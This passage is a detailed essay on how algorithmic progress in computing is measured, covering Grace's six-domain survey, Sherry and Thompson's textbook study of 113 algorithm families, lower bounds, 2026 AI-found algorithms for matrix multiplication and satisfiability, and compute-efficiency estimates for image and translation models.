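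Moore's law also leaves out the gain from using more processors at once. The chapter compares winners of the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for the fastest scientific application of the year. Their speed rose 35,000-fold between 1988 and 2003, 35 times the chapter's estimate for Moore's law alone. Algorithmic gains therefore look much smaller when compared with the speedup of the largest machines than when compared with Moore's law.

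Spin systems are also an unusually favourable case. The traditional method changes one spin at a time, which is extremely slow near the temperature at which a material loses its magnetism, because huge blocks of spins line up there. Newer methods can flip a whole cluster in one step. Far from that temperature, the traditional method works reasonably well, so a 10-million-fold speedup can only apply to some temperatures and grid sizes.

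Other calculations in the same chapter had improved less. Most methods for calculating how electrons behave in a material took a number of steps proportional to N³ or worse, where N is the number of atoms. A computer 1,000 times as fast could therefore handle at most ten times as many atoms in the same time. Researchers were trying to develop methods whose number of steps grows in proportion to N. The chapter gives no historical speedup for these calculations, so someone collecting rates of progress from it would find a figure only for spin systems.

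The chapter ends by recommending that the department quadruple the budget of a $6 million programme in which nanoscience modellers and mathematicians work together. The programme had funded only four of 34 proposals. Making the case for more funding gave the writers a reason to choose the spin-system example over a less impressive one, though that doesn't make the figure false.

### Fusion simulations

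Fusion researchers simulate plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into electrons and nuclei, to learn how magnetic fields can confine it. *Plasma Science Contribution to the SCaLeS Report* (Jardin, 2003) includes a chart of the "effective speed" of these simulations over about 30 years. Effective speed is presumably the speed a computer would need to do the same simulation with the original methods. The chart also appears in the second volume.

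Grace concluded from the chart that software had contributed about as much as hardware. But she noted that the chart came with little explanation and that its examples were probably chosen to show progress, given the report's "apparent agenda" of encouraging support for such simulations. Jardin expected the trend to continue. He estimated that a complete model of a fusion reactor would cost about $20 million a year for 5 to 15 years, excluding hardware.

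It is also hard to tell whether old and new fusion simulations perform the same task. Jardin credits the gains to better "formulation" as well as better algorithms, and a new formulation can change which physical effects the program includes. Most turbulence simulations of the time modelled the nuclei in detail but simplified the electrons, and he considered this inadequate for quantitative predictions about real experiments. A satisfiability solver's solution is easy to check, but a reader of Grace's report observed that physics simulations have no equivalent check.

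A few years later, Keyes presented a plan for increasing effective speed by 12 orders of magnitude in ten years, enough to simulate ITER, an international fusion reactor in France. Hardware was to provide three orders of magnitude and software nine:

| Source of the gain | Orders of magnitude |
| --- | --- |
| Faster and more efficient processors | 1.5 |
| More processors at once | 1.5 |
| More accurate formulas, allowing fewer grid cells | 1 |
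| Grids that follow the magnetic field | 1 |
| Fine grids only where the plasma needs them | 4 |
| Solvers that allow longer time steps | 3 |

The nine orders of magnitude are relative to a simple method with a uniform grid and very short time steps. Some of the improvements already existed in other fields. In the same talk, Keyes described a flame simulation that had become 10,000 times faster by using a grid that is fine only where necessary. Much of the planned gain would therefore have come from bringing known ideas into fusion programs. That is useful progress for fusion researchers, but counting an idea as new in every field that adopts it would exaggerate how fast people invent better algorithms.

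### Grace's six domains

The fusion chart and the spin-system figure are the only evidence on physics simulations in Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published the report in 2013. The report's purpose was to learn something about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly become more capable by improving their own software.

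Grace reasoned that once intelligence depends on algorithms, it may improve about as quickly as algorithms do. If algorithms reliably become twice as good in six months to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. She also wanted to know whether progress comes smoothly or in jumps, since large jumps could let one group get far ahead of its competitors. She warned that future progress might be faster than past progress, because advanced AI systems would probably be more productive researchers than people and would attract more investment.

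Her headline result is that algorithms contributed 50–100% as much as hardware. Since speedups multiply, the simplest way to understand this is to count doublings: for every ten doublings from hardware, algorithms would add between five and ten. The table compares this range with her findings for each area, using hardware that doubles every two years where she gives only a yearly rate for the algorithms:

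| Area | Grace's finding | Algorithmic doublings per hardware doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfiability | about 10% less time each year | 0.3 |
| Chess and Go | about half of progress from hardware | 1 |
| Physics simulations | about half of progress from hardware | 1 |
| Factoring | hardware's share unclear | unknown |
| Mixed-integer programming | speed doubles each year | 2 |
| Machine learning | slowing gains in accuracy | unknown |

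Only games and physics simulations fall within 50–100%. The estimates for games are very uncertain, and those for physics come from a document written to obtain funding. The 50–100% figure is therefore better understood as a rough judgement about the middle of the domains' range than as an average of six measurements. Grace described the work as a "preliminary survey" and a "collection of first glances".

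### How a problem gets into the sample

Grace knew that her areas might not be typical, because the algorithms people talk about may be the ones that improved unusually fast or unusually slowly. She thought that Grötschel's production-planning problem, which PCAST made famous, was "very likely chosen to exhibit large speedups". She wrote that mixed-integer programming as a whole had also attracted attention because of its improvement.

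She advised readers to consider why someone had published a figure, and gave the Department of Energy report as an example. A researcher applying for funding can choose among many true speedups and has an incentive to choose a large one. PCAST was likewise writing for a president who could influence research budgets.

Organisers usually create a benchmark because people want progress on a problem, and the benchmark then draws further effort to it. Grace's data on face recognition come from a series of official evaluations in which error rates fell substantially. She also cites the US Department of Defense's biometrics budget, which rose from $377 million in 2007 to $770 million in 2011. The progress was real, but one would expect less on a problem with no benchmark and no sponsor.

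Some problems can't be included in a survey because nobody kept suitable records. Grace examined a collection of staff-scheduling problems with 48 benchmarks and 16 algorithms published over nine years, but results were missing for most combinations. She left out benchmarks with only one result, because that could mean either that nobody managed to improve on it or that nobody reported trying.

Even for a given problem, the qualities that are easy to measure may improve faster than the ones users care about. For example, it is easier to measure how well a speech recogniser works in one setting than how many settings it works in. Grace therefore expected most of her figures to overestimate the progress that matters. This won't always be true, because developers also try to make their programs general, easy to use and easy to maintain. Many of the scheduling researchers wanted an algorithm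 that could handle a wide range of problems, but a table of best scores doesn't show how wide that range is.

### Objections from readers

When MIRI announced the report online, one reader asked why these six areas were natural ones to examine. The reader wrote that most involved general problems of wide interest, but that chess and Go mainly showed what happens when people put a lot of effort into one narrow task. Another reader answered that Grace had probably chosen areas with easily available data "so as to start under the streetlight", a reference to an old joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Grace's introduction similarly describes a focus on areas where improvement is easy to measure.

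Readers also suggested other areas that would have considerably changed the overall picture of progress. One reader compared web browsers on the same hardware and found that Chrome in 2012 ran a JavaScript test 134 times as fast as an early version of Firefox had in 2002, an improvement of about 65% a year. Four large companies had been competing to make their browsers faster. Another reader mentioned a talk on verifiable computation, which lets someone check a remote computer's work without repeating it. The speaker had described an improvement of 20 orders of magnitude in three years, presumably because the earliest methods were far too slow to use.

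Including file compression would have lowered the average rate of progress. Mathematics limits how small a file can get without losing information, and one reader pointed out that fast algorithms already approach that limit in theory. A survey of browsers, verifiable computation and compression would have been as defensible as one of chess, factoring and scheduling, and it could have produced almost any average.

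### What an unrepresentative sample is good for

Grace argued that for many purposes the sample doesn't need to be representative. A forecaster who wants to know how fast AI could improve may care more about the fastest cases than the typical one, and a sample of successes is a good place to find them. That is a fair use of her data, as long as nobody treats the result as an average. The result isn't an upper limit either, as verifiable computation shows.

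She also argued that a trend found across very different areas probably continues beyond them. That argument depends on the areas having little else in common. Satisfiability and Go are different subjects, but both had active communities of researchers who competed and published their results. If that is why they improved, adding ten more areas with competitions would make the trend look more robust but no more likely to hold in areas without them. The trend also varies between areas, with estimates ranging from 0.3 to 2 algorithmic doublings per hardware doubling.

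A better defence is that important problems may be the right ones to study. According to Keyes, fusion researchers used 32% of the computing time at a major Department of Energy centre in 2003, and the fusion codes M3D and NIMROD spent well over 90% of their time solving systems of linear equations. A twofold speedup in those solvers would free up more computing time than a millionfold speedup in a program that hardly anyone runs. Progress on an important problem can also help with other problems. One of Grace's readers recalled that researchers in automated planning had made their programs about ten times faster by translating planning problems into satisfiability problems and running existing solvers on them.

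This defence works if the goal is to measure how much more useful work a computing centre can do. Heavily used algorithms should then count for more, and a random sample of textbook problems would be misleading. But the defence does not work if the goal is to estimate how quickly algorithms improve in general, perhaps to predict progress on a problem that few people have worked on yet, because the attention that heavily used algorithms receive makes them unrepresentative.

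Grace suggested that it might be better to get more reliable data on the same six areas, for example by running old programs on modern computers, before adding others. That would reduce the errors within each area, but the sample would still consist of problems that had attracted enough attention to leave good records.

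## What a survey of 113 problems found

A bigger sample of problems helps only if the problems aren't chosen for how much progress they show, so Sherry and Thompson took theirs from textbooks. They compared the courses of 20 leading university programmes in computer science and found the 11 subjects that overlapped most, such as cryptography, databases and robotics. For each subject they took one widely used textbook per decade since the 1960s. This gave only 57 books because some subjects, including bioinformatics, had no textbooks in the early decades.

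Sherry and Thompson included a problem if one of the books treated it as important and at least one research paper addressed it directly. The second condition excluded teaching exercises such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They ended up with 113 algorithm families and reconstructed their histories from more than 1,137 research papers.

The survey covered only exact algorithms, which guarantee a correct answer. A new algorithm counted as an improvement only if it lowered the family's worst-case asymptotic complexity. The average family has eight algorithms, but only 1.44 improvements after the first one. Even quicksort, one of the most widely used sorting methods, doesn't count, because it takes O(n²) steps in the worst case, while the older merge sort takes O(n log n).

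Sherry and Thompson calculated a yearly rate for each family by spreading its total speedup over the years since its first algorithm, or since 1940 if that algorithm is older. Without the 1940 cutoff, families that began with ancient Greek methods would have rates close to zero. They measured hardware progress with SPECInt, a benchmark that times processors on a fixed set of programs. SPECInt scores rose by about 32% a year from 1978 to 2017.

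### Half of the families barely improved

Sherry and Thompson calculated rates for 110 of the families, leaving out three whose old and new formulas were too different to compare:

| Input size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even for large inputs, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. The median family improved faster than hardware only once inputs reached a size of about a trillion.

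The extreme families are mostly problems that once took exponential time and now take polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. One is matrix chain multiplication, which means finding the order of multiplying a series of matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) that takes the fewest individual multiplications. Liu (2021), in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, gives an example with matrices of size 6 × 5, 5 × 8 and 8 × 4. Starting with the first two takes 432 multiplications, while starting with the last two takes 280. The number of possible orders grows exponentially with the number of matrices, so checking them all soon becomes impractical. In 1973 Godbole published an O(n³) method, and in the early 1980s Hu and Shing found one that takes O(n log n) steps.

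The exact rates for such families mean very little. Suppose an algorithm that takes n³ steps replaces one that takes 2ⁿ, and we spread the gain over 50 years. At n = 1,000, the improvement is about 700,000-fold a year. At n = 1 million, the yearly factor has more than 6,000 digits. "More than 1,000% a year" is best read as meaning that a problem of this size went from impossible to possible.

Input size matters for ordinary improvements too. The best methods for nearest-neighbour search take about log n steps instead of n, so their speedup grows from 15-fold with 100 stored items to about 4 million-fold with 100 million. An algorithm family that went from O(n²) to O(n) over 60 years would have improved by 12% a year at n = 1,000, 26% at n = 1 million and 41% at n = 1 billion. It would therefore have improved more slowly than hardware at n = 1 million but faster at n = 1 billion.

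Summaries of the study tend to cite the results for larger inputs. MIT News reported the 43% figure, for "large computing problems". Sherry and Thompson's introduction gives a range of 30–43% for "moderate-sized" ones, which leaves out the 18% at n = 1,000. For some problems, a billion items is more than a moderate size. At a billion steps per second, an O(n³) algorithm would take about 32 billion years to process a billion items, and an O(n²) algorithm would take 32 years. Switching from the first to the second counts as a billion-fold speedup, even though both are too slow for almost any use.

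The results depend less on how the problems are divided into families. Sherry and Thompson's earlier draft had 128 families instead of 113, partly because they drew the boundaries differently. At the three input sizes, 17%, 30% and 45% of those families beat hardware, and the medians were the same as in the final version. This is reassuring because some of the boundaries are debatable. For example, Liu's list of the 113 families has separate entries for creating a self-balancing search tree, inserting an item, deleting one and searching for one. But both versions used the same textbooks, so their agreement isn't evidence that the results hold for problems outside those books.

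### Rare jumps

The 113 families had only 163 improvements between them over about eighty years. Sherry and Thompson calculated that in any given year, an O(n³) family had a 1.55% chance of moving to O(n²), and an O(n²) family had a 0.5% chance of moving to O(n). Over a 15-year period, like the one in PCAST's linear programming example, about four in five O(n³) families would not move to O(n²).

Processors became noticeably faster every few years, but the algorithms for a given problem may not improve for decades and then become a thousand times faster in one step. A case study that covers a short period will therefore usually find either no progress or an enormous amount.

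Part of this contrast comes from how Sherry and Thompson measured progress. Chess programs and satisfiability solvers often improve through small adjustments that leave the worst-case complexity unchanged, so a survey of asymptotic improvements would not include them. The evidence for jumps is therefore stronger for new algorithms in the textbook sense than for the software people run.

Improvements have also become rarer. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of the families known at the time. By the 2010s this had fallen to 7%, according to Liu. Researchers may have exhausted the easy ideas, moved on to approximate methods, or reached the theoretical limit for many problems.

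### What six problems can tell us

These results make it possible to estimate how badly a small sample can mislead. Suppose that half of all algorithm families have improved and half have not, and that someone picks six at random. The chance that all six have improved is

(1/2)⁶ = 1/64, or about 2%.

If 14% of families are extreme, the chance of picking at least one of them is

1 − 0.86⁶ ≈ 60%.

About 40% of such samples contain no extreme family, another 40% contain one, and 20% contain two or more. Two careful researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether algorithms ever improve much faster than hardware, just because they sampled different problems.

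The margin of error shrinks slowly as the sample grows. If 30% of all families improved faster than hardware, an estimate from six random families has a margin of error of roughly 37 percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 80 families. A single example, such as the production-planning model, has a 14% chance of showing extreme progress and about a 50% chance of showing hardly any.

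All six of Grace's domains had improved, which by this calculation would happen only 2% of the time. That isn't a fair test of her report, because she did not draw her domains from Sherry and Thompson's population. Factoring and linear programming are on Liu's list of the 113 families, but satisfiability, mixed-integer programming, chess and Go are not. Grace also compared the performance of programs on particular instances, whereas Sherry and Thompson compared worst-case running times. Every known satisfiability solver still takes exponential or nearly exponential time in the worst case on any input of practical size, so the field would show no improvement under Sherry and Thompson's rules, even though its programs became thousands of times faster on some instances.

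The calculation therefore illustrates what happens when progress varies this much between problems. It doesn't measure how biased any real case study is. Grace could have picked her domains at random from the programs people use and still found progress in all of them.

### Which average describes computing?

The median is easy to interpret as the improvement on a typical textbook problem. It is also robust, because it is the same whether an extreme family improved 1,000-fold or by a factor with thousands of digits. But this makes it of little use to someone who works on one of the extreme problems.

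An arithmetic mean is much worse. In the example of going from 2ⁿ to n³, one family improved by a factor of about 10⁶⁰²⁰ a year at n = 1 million. Even if the other 109 families had made no progress, the mean would be about 10⁶⁰¹⁸. The geometric mean reduces the influence of extreme values in solver tests, but here it would still be about 10⁵⁵ a year, entirely because of that one family.

For a computing centre, the best average would give more weight to the problems that take up the most computing time. Sherry and Thompson gave every family the same weight, so deleting an item from a search tree counts as much as multiplying matrices. Weighting by use sounds simple, but the result depends on when one measures the use. In this invented example, a centre spends its time on three problems:

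| Problem | Share of computing time | Speedup from a new algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 1 |
| B | 30% | 10 |
| C | 20% | 1 million |

If these are the shares before the improvements, the same work now takes 0.5 + 0.03 + 0.0000002, or about 53% of the original time. The centre is now 1.9 times as fast, and further progress on B and C alone could not make it more than twice as fast as it was originally. But people run more of whatever becomes faster. If the table instead shows the shares after the improvements, the old algorithms would have taken about 200,000 times as long to do the centre's current work (0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 1,000,000).

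Both answers are correct. The first applies to a centre that wants to finish its existing work sooner. The second includes calculations that nobody would have attempted with the old methods, and their value is hard to judge. People probably disagree so much about whether algorithms or hardware contributed more because some are thinking of the jobs that computers already did and others of the jobs that became possible.

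### Do step counts predict speed?

The survey's rates would be too high if newer algorithms usually had larger constant factors. Only 11% of the papers in the survey's database state the full number of steps. For many of the rest, Sherry and Thompson worked out the number from the published outline of the algorithm. Counting sort, for example, is O(n), but its outline has four loops that each go through n items, so it takes 4n steps.

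They managed this for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families. At n = 1 million, including the constants barely changed the measured improvement. In families that went from exponential to polynomial time, the constants shrank by 28% on average. Moderate errors in the constants would not change the results much. If the latest algorithm in a family had a constant ten times as large as the first one's, an improvement rate of 15% a year over 50 years would fall to 10%.

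The check is less informative about the other 35% of families. Sherry and Thompson point out that complicated algorithms may have larger constants and be harder to count. Their example is fast matrix multiplication. The Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 and its successors have the best asymptotic complexity, but their constants are so large that Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation, and decades of measured progress in this family therefore had no effect on actual running times.

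Sherry and Thompson's treatment of exponential algorithms has the opposite effect. Replacing a method that takes 2²ⁿ steps with one that takes 2ⁿ gives a speedup of 2 to the power of a billion at n = 1 billion, but no computer could run either method at that size. They therefore set the improvement to zero whenever a family went from one exponential or factorial algorithm to another. This makes sense for a billion items but much less for small inputs. Trying every route for a travelling salesman with 20 stops means checking about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ orders, which takes almost four years at a billion a second. A method from the 1960s that stores the best partial routes needs about n² × 2ⁿ steps, which takes less than half a second at the same rate, yet the survey's rule counts this improvement as zero.

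Worst-case analysis can also overrate an algorithm that is of little use in practice. Linear programming is one of the 113 families, and the standard versions of the simplex algorithm take exponential time in the worst case. The great advance on this measure was the ellipsoid method of 1979, which was the first to guarantee polynomial time but was far too slow in practice to replace simplex. Switching to a better version of simplex counts as no progress, although it explains part of the progress in Bixby's tests. The most famous case study and the largest survey therefore measure almost entirely different improvements in linear programming.

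Taking the problems from textbooks could bias the results in either direction. Textbook authors probably like problems with a clever fast solution, because these are good for teaching, so problems on which nobody has beaten brute force may be under-represented. This would make the survey overestimate progress over a problem's whole history. But Liu warns that textbook problems are likely to be very well studied, with more of the work already done, which would make recent progress look slower than in younger fields.

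### Memory, parallel computers and approximate answers

Sherry and Thompson excluded algorithms that save memory without saving steps, spread the same work over several processors, or give approximate answers. Later studies by members of the same MIT group have covered all three kinds, using almost the same problems.

*How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) examines more than 800 algorithms for 118 problems. It counts only working memory, not the input and output. For nearly 80% of the problems, memory use had not improved asymptotically since the first algorithm. Many had little room to improve, because for 84% of the problems the best algorithm needs working memory at most proportional to the size of the input. Where memory use improved, it did so faster than the access speed of memory chips, which Rome and colleagues estimate has risen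 by only 3% a year since 2000.

Including memory would therefore add some real gains, but few families would leave the group that showed no improvement. It would also make "the best algorithm" harder to define, because in 17% of the families one algorithm is faster and another needs less memory. This was briefly true of the maximum subarray problem. Shamos's method was faster than its predecessors but used slightly more memory, and then Kadane's method matched or beat all of them in both speed and memory.

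Tontici (2024), in *Progress in Parallel Algorithms*, found that since the 1980s more problems have had parallel improvements than sequential ones. According to Li and colleagues, who summarise his results, over half of the problems have at least one parallel algorithm. The usual speedups range from 10- or 100-fold on a personal computer to about a million-fold on a supercomputer. Whether this counts as algorithmic progress depends on what is held fixed. A parallel algorithm fits the definition because it lets a given supercomputer finish sooner, but it doesn't reduce the total work and brings no gain on a single processor.

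Li and colleagues studied approximation, which could plausibly help many of the slow families because users can often accept a small error. Only about 20% of the 118 problems had significant asymptotic gains from it, and 85–90% showed no noticeable speedup over the best exact algorithm. For 60 of the problems, there were no approximation algorithms, either because nobody had been interested enough to design one or because an approximate answer makes no sense, as with yes-or-no questions.

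Some gains were large. Between a quarter and a third of the problems that need more than polynomial time to solve exactly can be approximated in polynomial time. Other gains were modest. The usual exact methods take about V³ steps to find the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network with V points. An algorithm from 1999 takes about V^2.5 steps, apart from a small logarithmic factor, but its paths can be up to two links too long. With 10,000 points, this reduces the number of steps by a factor of less than 100.

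Approximation follows the same pattern as exact algorithms, with most problems unchanged and a few transformed. Li and colleagues conclude that neural networks, which also give approximate answers, will often lack guarantees of accuracy if textbook problems are representative of what people want to compute. That is a large assumption, because tasks like recognising speech or translating a sentence have no exact mathematical definition, and the survey contains no such problems. Their results also concern guarantees for every possible input, but a method without any guarantee can still work well on the inputs people give it.

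### How much improvement is left

To try to explain the decline in new improvements, Liu collected lower bounds for the 113 families. A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm can solve a problem in fewer than a certain number of steps. The standard example is sorting n items by comparing them. The items can be in n! different orders, and each comparison at best halves the number of orders that remain possible, so sorting takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons, which is about 8,530 for 1,000 items. Merge sort needs roughly 10,000. Both numbers grow in proportion to n log n, so comparison sorting can't be improved asymptotically.

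Liu counted 64% of the families as already at their limit and another 15% as close to it. A low rate of progress can therefore mean either that no better algorithm is possible or that nobody has found one yet. A table of yearly rates doesn't distinguish these cases, but a future jump is possible only in the second.

The 64% includes many problems for which the limit is less certain. Liu counted problems like the travelling salesman as optimal because they are NP-hard, so they have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. Li and colleagues, citing Liu's thesis and a later working paper, put the share of optimal problems at around half. If we count only the polynomial-time problems that Liu lists as optimal, the share is 50 of 113, or 44%.

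Liu also found only four families in which a jump from exponential to polynomial time remained possible, assuming P ≠ NP. Such jumps produced most of the 14% of families with extreme rates of improvement. If her bounds are right, algorithms for textbook problems can't repeat their largest past improvements.

### Algorithms discovered by AI

In autumn 2026, AI systems settled some of the questions that Liu had to leave open. The clearest case is matrix multiplication. The schoolbook method for multiplying two tables with N rows and N columns takes about N³ operations. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 researchers had lowered it to about 2.371. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models reached 2.25 in early October, a result that several mathematicians then reproduced by their own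 methods. In November, OpenAI published a proof that no algorithm has a lower exponent.

By Sherry and Thompson's method, which ignores constant factors, the speedups over the schoolbook method are:

| Exponent | Year | Tables with 1 million numbers each | Tables with 1 billion numbers each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.81 | 1969 | 3.7 | 7.2 |
| 2.371 | 2024 | 77 | 680 |
| 2.25 | 2026 | 178 | 2,400 |

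Averaged over the years since 1940, the new algorithm raises the family's rate of improvement for a million numbers from 5.2% to 6.2% a year, still far below hardware's rate. Maier expects no change in practical computing, because the result concerns how the number of operations grows for ever larger tables. The lower bound may matter more for the survey, because it shows that a family with decades of slow progress can't improve any further, except in its constant factors.

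The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, had a similar breakthrough. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that OpenAI found that the transform requires about N × √(log N) operations for a signal with N values, instead of the N × log N used by the standard method since the 1960s. For a signal with a billion values, that saves a factor of about 5.5, ignoring constant factors. A new algorithm with a moderately larger constant factor would lose that advantage. The Fourier transform isn't on Liu's list of families, so this result would not change the survey's figures.

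Another discovery weakens some of the lower bounds. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that satisfiability problems with three variables per condition require exponential time in the worst case. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October 2026. About 15% of Liu's lower bounds depend on either P ≠ NP, which is unproved, or a stronger version of the hypothesis, which is now false too.

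Sequence alignment is one of the problems in the survey that this affects. The problem is to find the smallest number of edits that turn one string of letters into another, and biologists use it to compare DNA. An O(n²) algorithm has existed since 1968. In 2015, two teams showed that no algorithm could be substantially faster if the stronger hypothesis was true, so Liu counted the problem as finished. The problem may still be finished, but the 2015 proofs no longer show that it is.

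The new satisfiability algorithms are useless in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. According to Voss, Anthropic's algorithm needs more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables to beat brute force. No computer could store such an input. Sherry and Thompson's rule of counting a change as zero when the problem stays "too large to do" would probably give the right answer here. The asymptotic formulas alone would suggest an enormous speedup at a million variables.

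So far, these results have changed what researchers know about the limits of algorithms much more than they have changed how fast programs run, but that may not last. Aaronson expects AI systems to find more algorithms, including some that break encryption now in use. Much of that encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Liu found only the trivial lower bound for factoring, which is the time it takes to read the number. A practical polynomial-time method would place factoring among the families with extreme rates.

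## Measuring progress in machine learning: from one benchmark to hundreds of models

Counting the steps for a given input size, as Sherry and Thompson did, doesn't work for an image classifier, because a classifier has no exact answer to reach and inputs of the same size can differ in difficulty. A thousand photographs of dog breeds may be much harder to tell apart than a thousand photographs of vehicles. Hernandez and Brown avoided both problems by fixing a level of performance and measuring the compute needed to train a model to reach it.

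The result is a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an improvement cuts the training compute needed for the same performance:

compute-equivalent gain = training compute (old method) / training compute (new method)

The transformer, a neural-network design from 2017, became the basis of most language models. Hernandez and Brown found that a transformer needed 1/61 of the training compute to match a 2014 system on a standard English-to-French translation test, which is a compute-equivalent gain of 61.

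Counting operations, unlike counting dollars, also removes the effect of hardware without requiring an old computer. In DawnBench, a contest to train image classifiers to a fixed accuracy, the cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. Hernandez and Brown found only a tenfold fall in training compute for the same accuracy, over a longer period. The lower price reflects not only better algorithms but also faster chips, cheaper cloud computing and programs that use the chips more fully.

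### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Geoffrey Hinton's team won the 2012 ImageNet competition with a classifier called AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown retrained AlexNet and a range of later designs, and recorded how much compute each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, measured as having the right label among the first five guesses for 79.1% of the test images. By 2019, EfficientNet could do this with 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Training efficiency therefore improved by 72% a year over seven years, compared with 41% a year for hardware that doubles in speed every two years.

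A new design can save compute by going through the training images fewer times or by performing fewer operations on each pass. The two factors multiply:

| Classifier | Saving from fewer passes | Saving per pass | Compute-equivalent gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet performed more operations per pass than AlexNet, but it learned so much more from each pass that it still came out ahead.

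The figure of 44 is sensitive to small decisions. AlexNet trained for 90 passes over the training data but had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62. If its developers had stopped there, giving up 0.3 percentage points, the gain would have been 30 instead of 44.

Hernandez and Brown also changed the schedule for the learning rate, which controls how much a network adjusts after each batch of images. The usual settings cut the rate sharply after 30 passes through the training images, and many of the newer designs reached AlexNet's accuracy right after that cut. They instead lowered the rate gradually for every design except AlexNet. This often made a design two to four times more efficient by their measure, with little effect on its final accuracy. The change is defensible, since nobody had tuned the newer designs to reach a low accuracy quickly, but it accounts for a substantial part of the 44-fold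 efficiency gain they reported.

They also collected a few comparisons from other tasks. The last column converts them to a yearly factor:

| Task | Old and new system | Gain | Period | Yearly factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images, AlexNet's accuracy | AlexNet, EfficientNet | 44 | 7 years | 1.7 |
| Images, higher accuracy | ResNet, EfficientNet | 10 | 4 years | 1.8 |
| Translation | Seq2Seq, transformer | 61 | 3 years | 3.9 |
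| Translation | GNMT, transformer | 9 | 1 year | 9 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | 8 | 1 year | 8 |
| Dota 2 (a video game) | OpenAI Five, a later rerun | 5 | 2 months | 16,000 |

The Dota figure shows why the measurement period matters. OpenAI was retraining its own program, knowing what had worked before, and such an improvement should not be expected to repeat six times a year. Hernandez and Brown warn that the Go and Dota results come from single research groups over short periods and so belong to "a different regime" from the others. Even so, if Go programs had become only three times more efficient over the following five years, their average rate of improvement over the whole period would still have slightly exceeded the rate for images.

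### What one accuracy level can represent

Hernandez and Brown were surprised that the two accuracy levels for images gave such similar rates. A wider range of levels gives a different picture. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated how quickly the required compute fell for five levels, this time counting only a classifier's first guess:

| Accuracy to reach | Months for required compute to halve | Yearly factor |
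| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 7.7 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| 84% | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| 88% | 0.67 | 250,000 |

AlexNet's accuracy on this scale is about 63%, near the bottom of the table. Early designs might not reach 88% with any amount of compute, so nearly all of the improvement at that level counts as algorithmic. The old integer programming solvers that never finished caused the same difficulty.

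Measuring progress at a fixed accuracy level can also miss advances. VGG-11, an influential design from 2014, reached a higher final accuracy than AlexNet but needed more compute at every level both could reach, so it looks like a step backwards when measured at AlexNet's accuracy.

As with chess engines, the estimate of progress also depends on whether the new method has to match the old one's performance or the old method has to match the new one's, a difficulty that Anson Ho raises for AI. Hernandez and Brown measured how much less compute new designs need to match an old one. The extra compute old designs would need to match new ones is often more relevant to the growth of AI capabilities, but measuring it directly would mean training obsolete designs at enormous expense.

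This is one reason they think 44 is too low. AlexNet did something no earlier program could do, and the measurement starts only after that breakthrough. They also suggest that scaling up an earlier game-playing method to AlphaGo's level could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. A case study that starts with AlphaGo would not include any of that gain.

Their choice of tasks probably has the opposite effect. All of the tasks had attracted heavy investment, and researchers agreed that progress on them had been large. Hernandez and Brown expected similar rates for other tasks of that kind, but were unsure whether the same techniques would help much with, for example, certain kinds of reasoning. The factor of 44 is therefore a poor guide to progress on tasks outside this group, just as Bixby's production-planning model is a poor guide to progress in sorting.

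### Fitting one curve to many models

Instead of fixing an accuracy level, one can collect many trained models and fit a formula that predicts performance from the amount of compute and the year. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for ImageNet, building on an earlier collection of 124 vision models. They first defined an "effective" compute budget:

log(effective compute budget) = a + b × (year − 2012) + c × log(training compute)

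A similar formula gives an effective data budget. Predicted accuracy is the product of two S-shaped functions, one for each budget, so a shortage of either compute or data limits it.

The ratio of b to c gives the rate of algorithmic progress. The best fit was b = 0.159 and c = 0.154. One year of research therefore raised accuracy by as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or 2.8, and required compute halved every

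0.693 × 0.154 / 0.159 = 0.67 years, or eight months.

Repeating the fit on random resamples of the data gave an average of nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of four to 25 months. That interval corresponds to yearly gains of about 1.4 to 8 times.

Nine months is much shorter than the 16 months Hernandez and Brown found. Erdil and Besiroglu partly attribute the difference to the low accuracy level in the older study, but their table shows less than eight months near AlexNet's level, so the level can't explain most of the difference. Hernandez and Brown's retraining of AlexNet may have mattered more. They used a modern version that probably started from better initial values than the original, which made the old design look more efficient. Erdil and Besiroglu used only results from the original papers.

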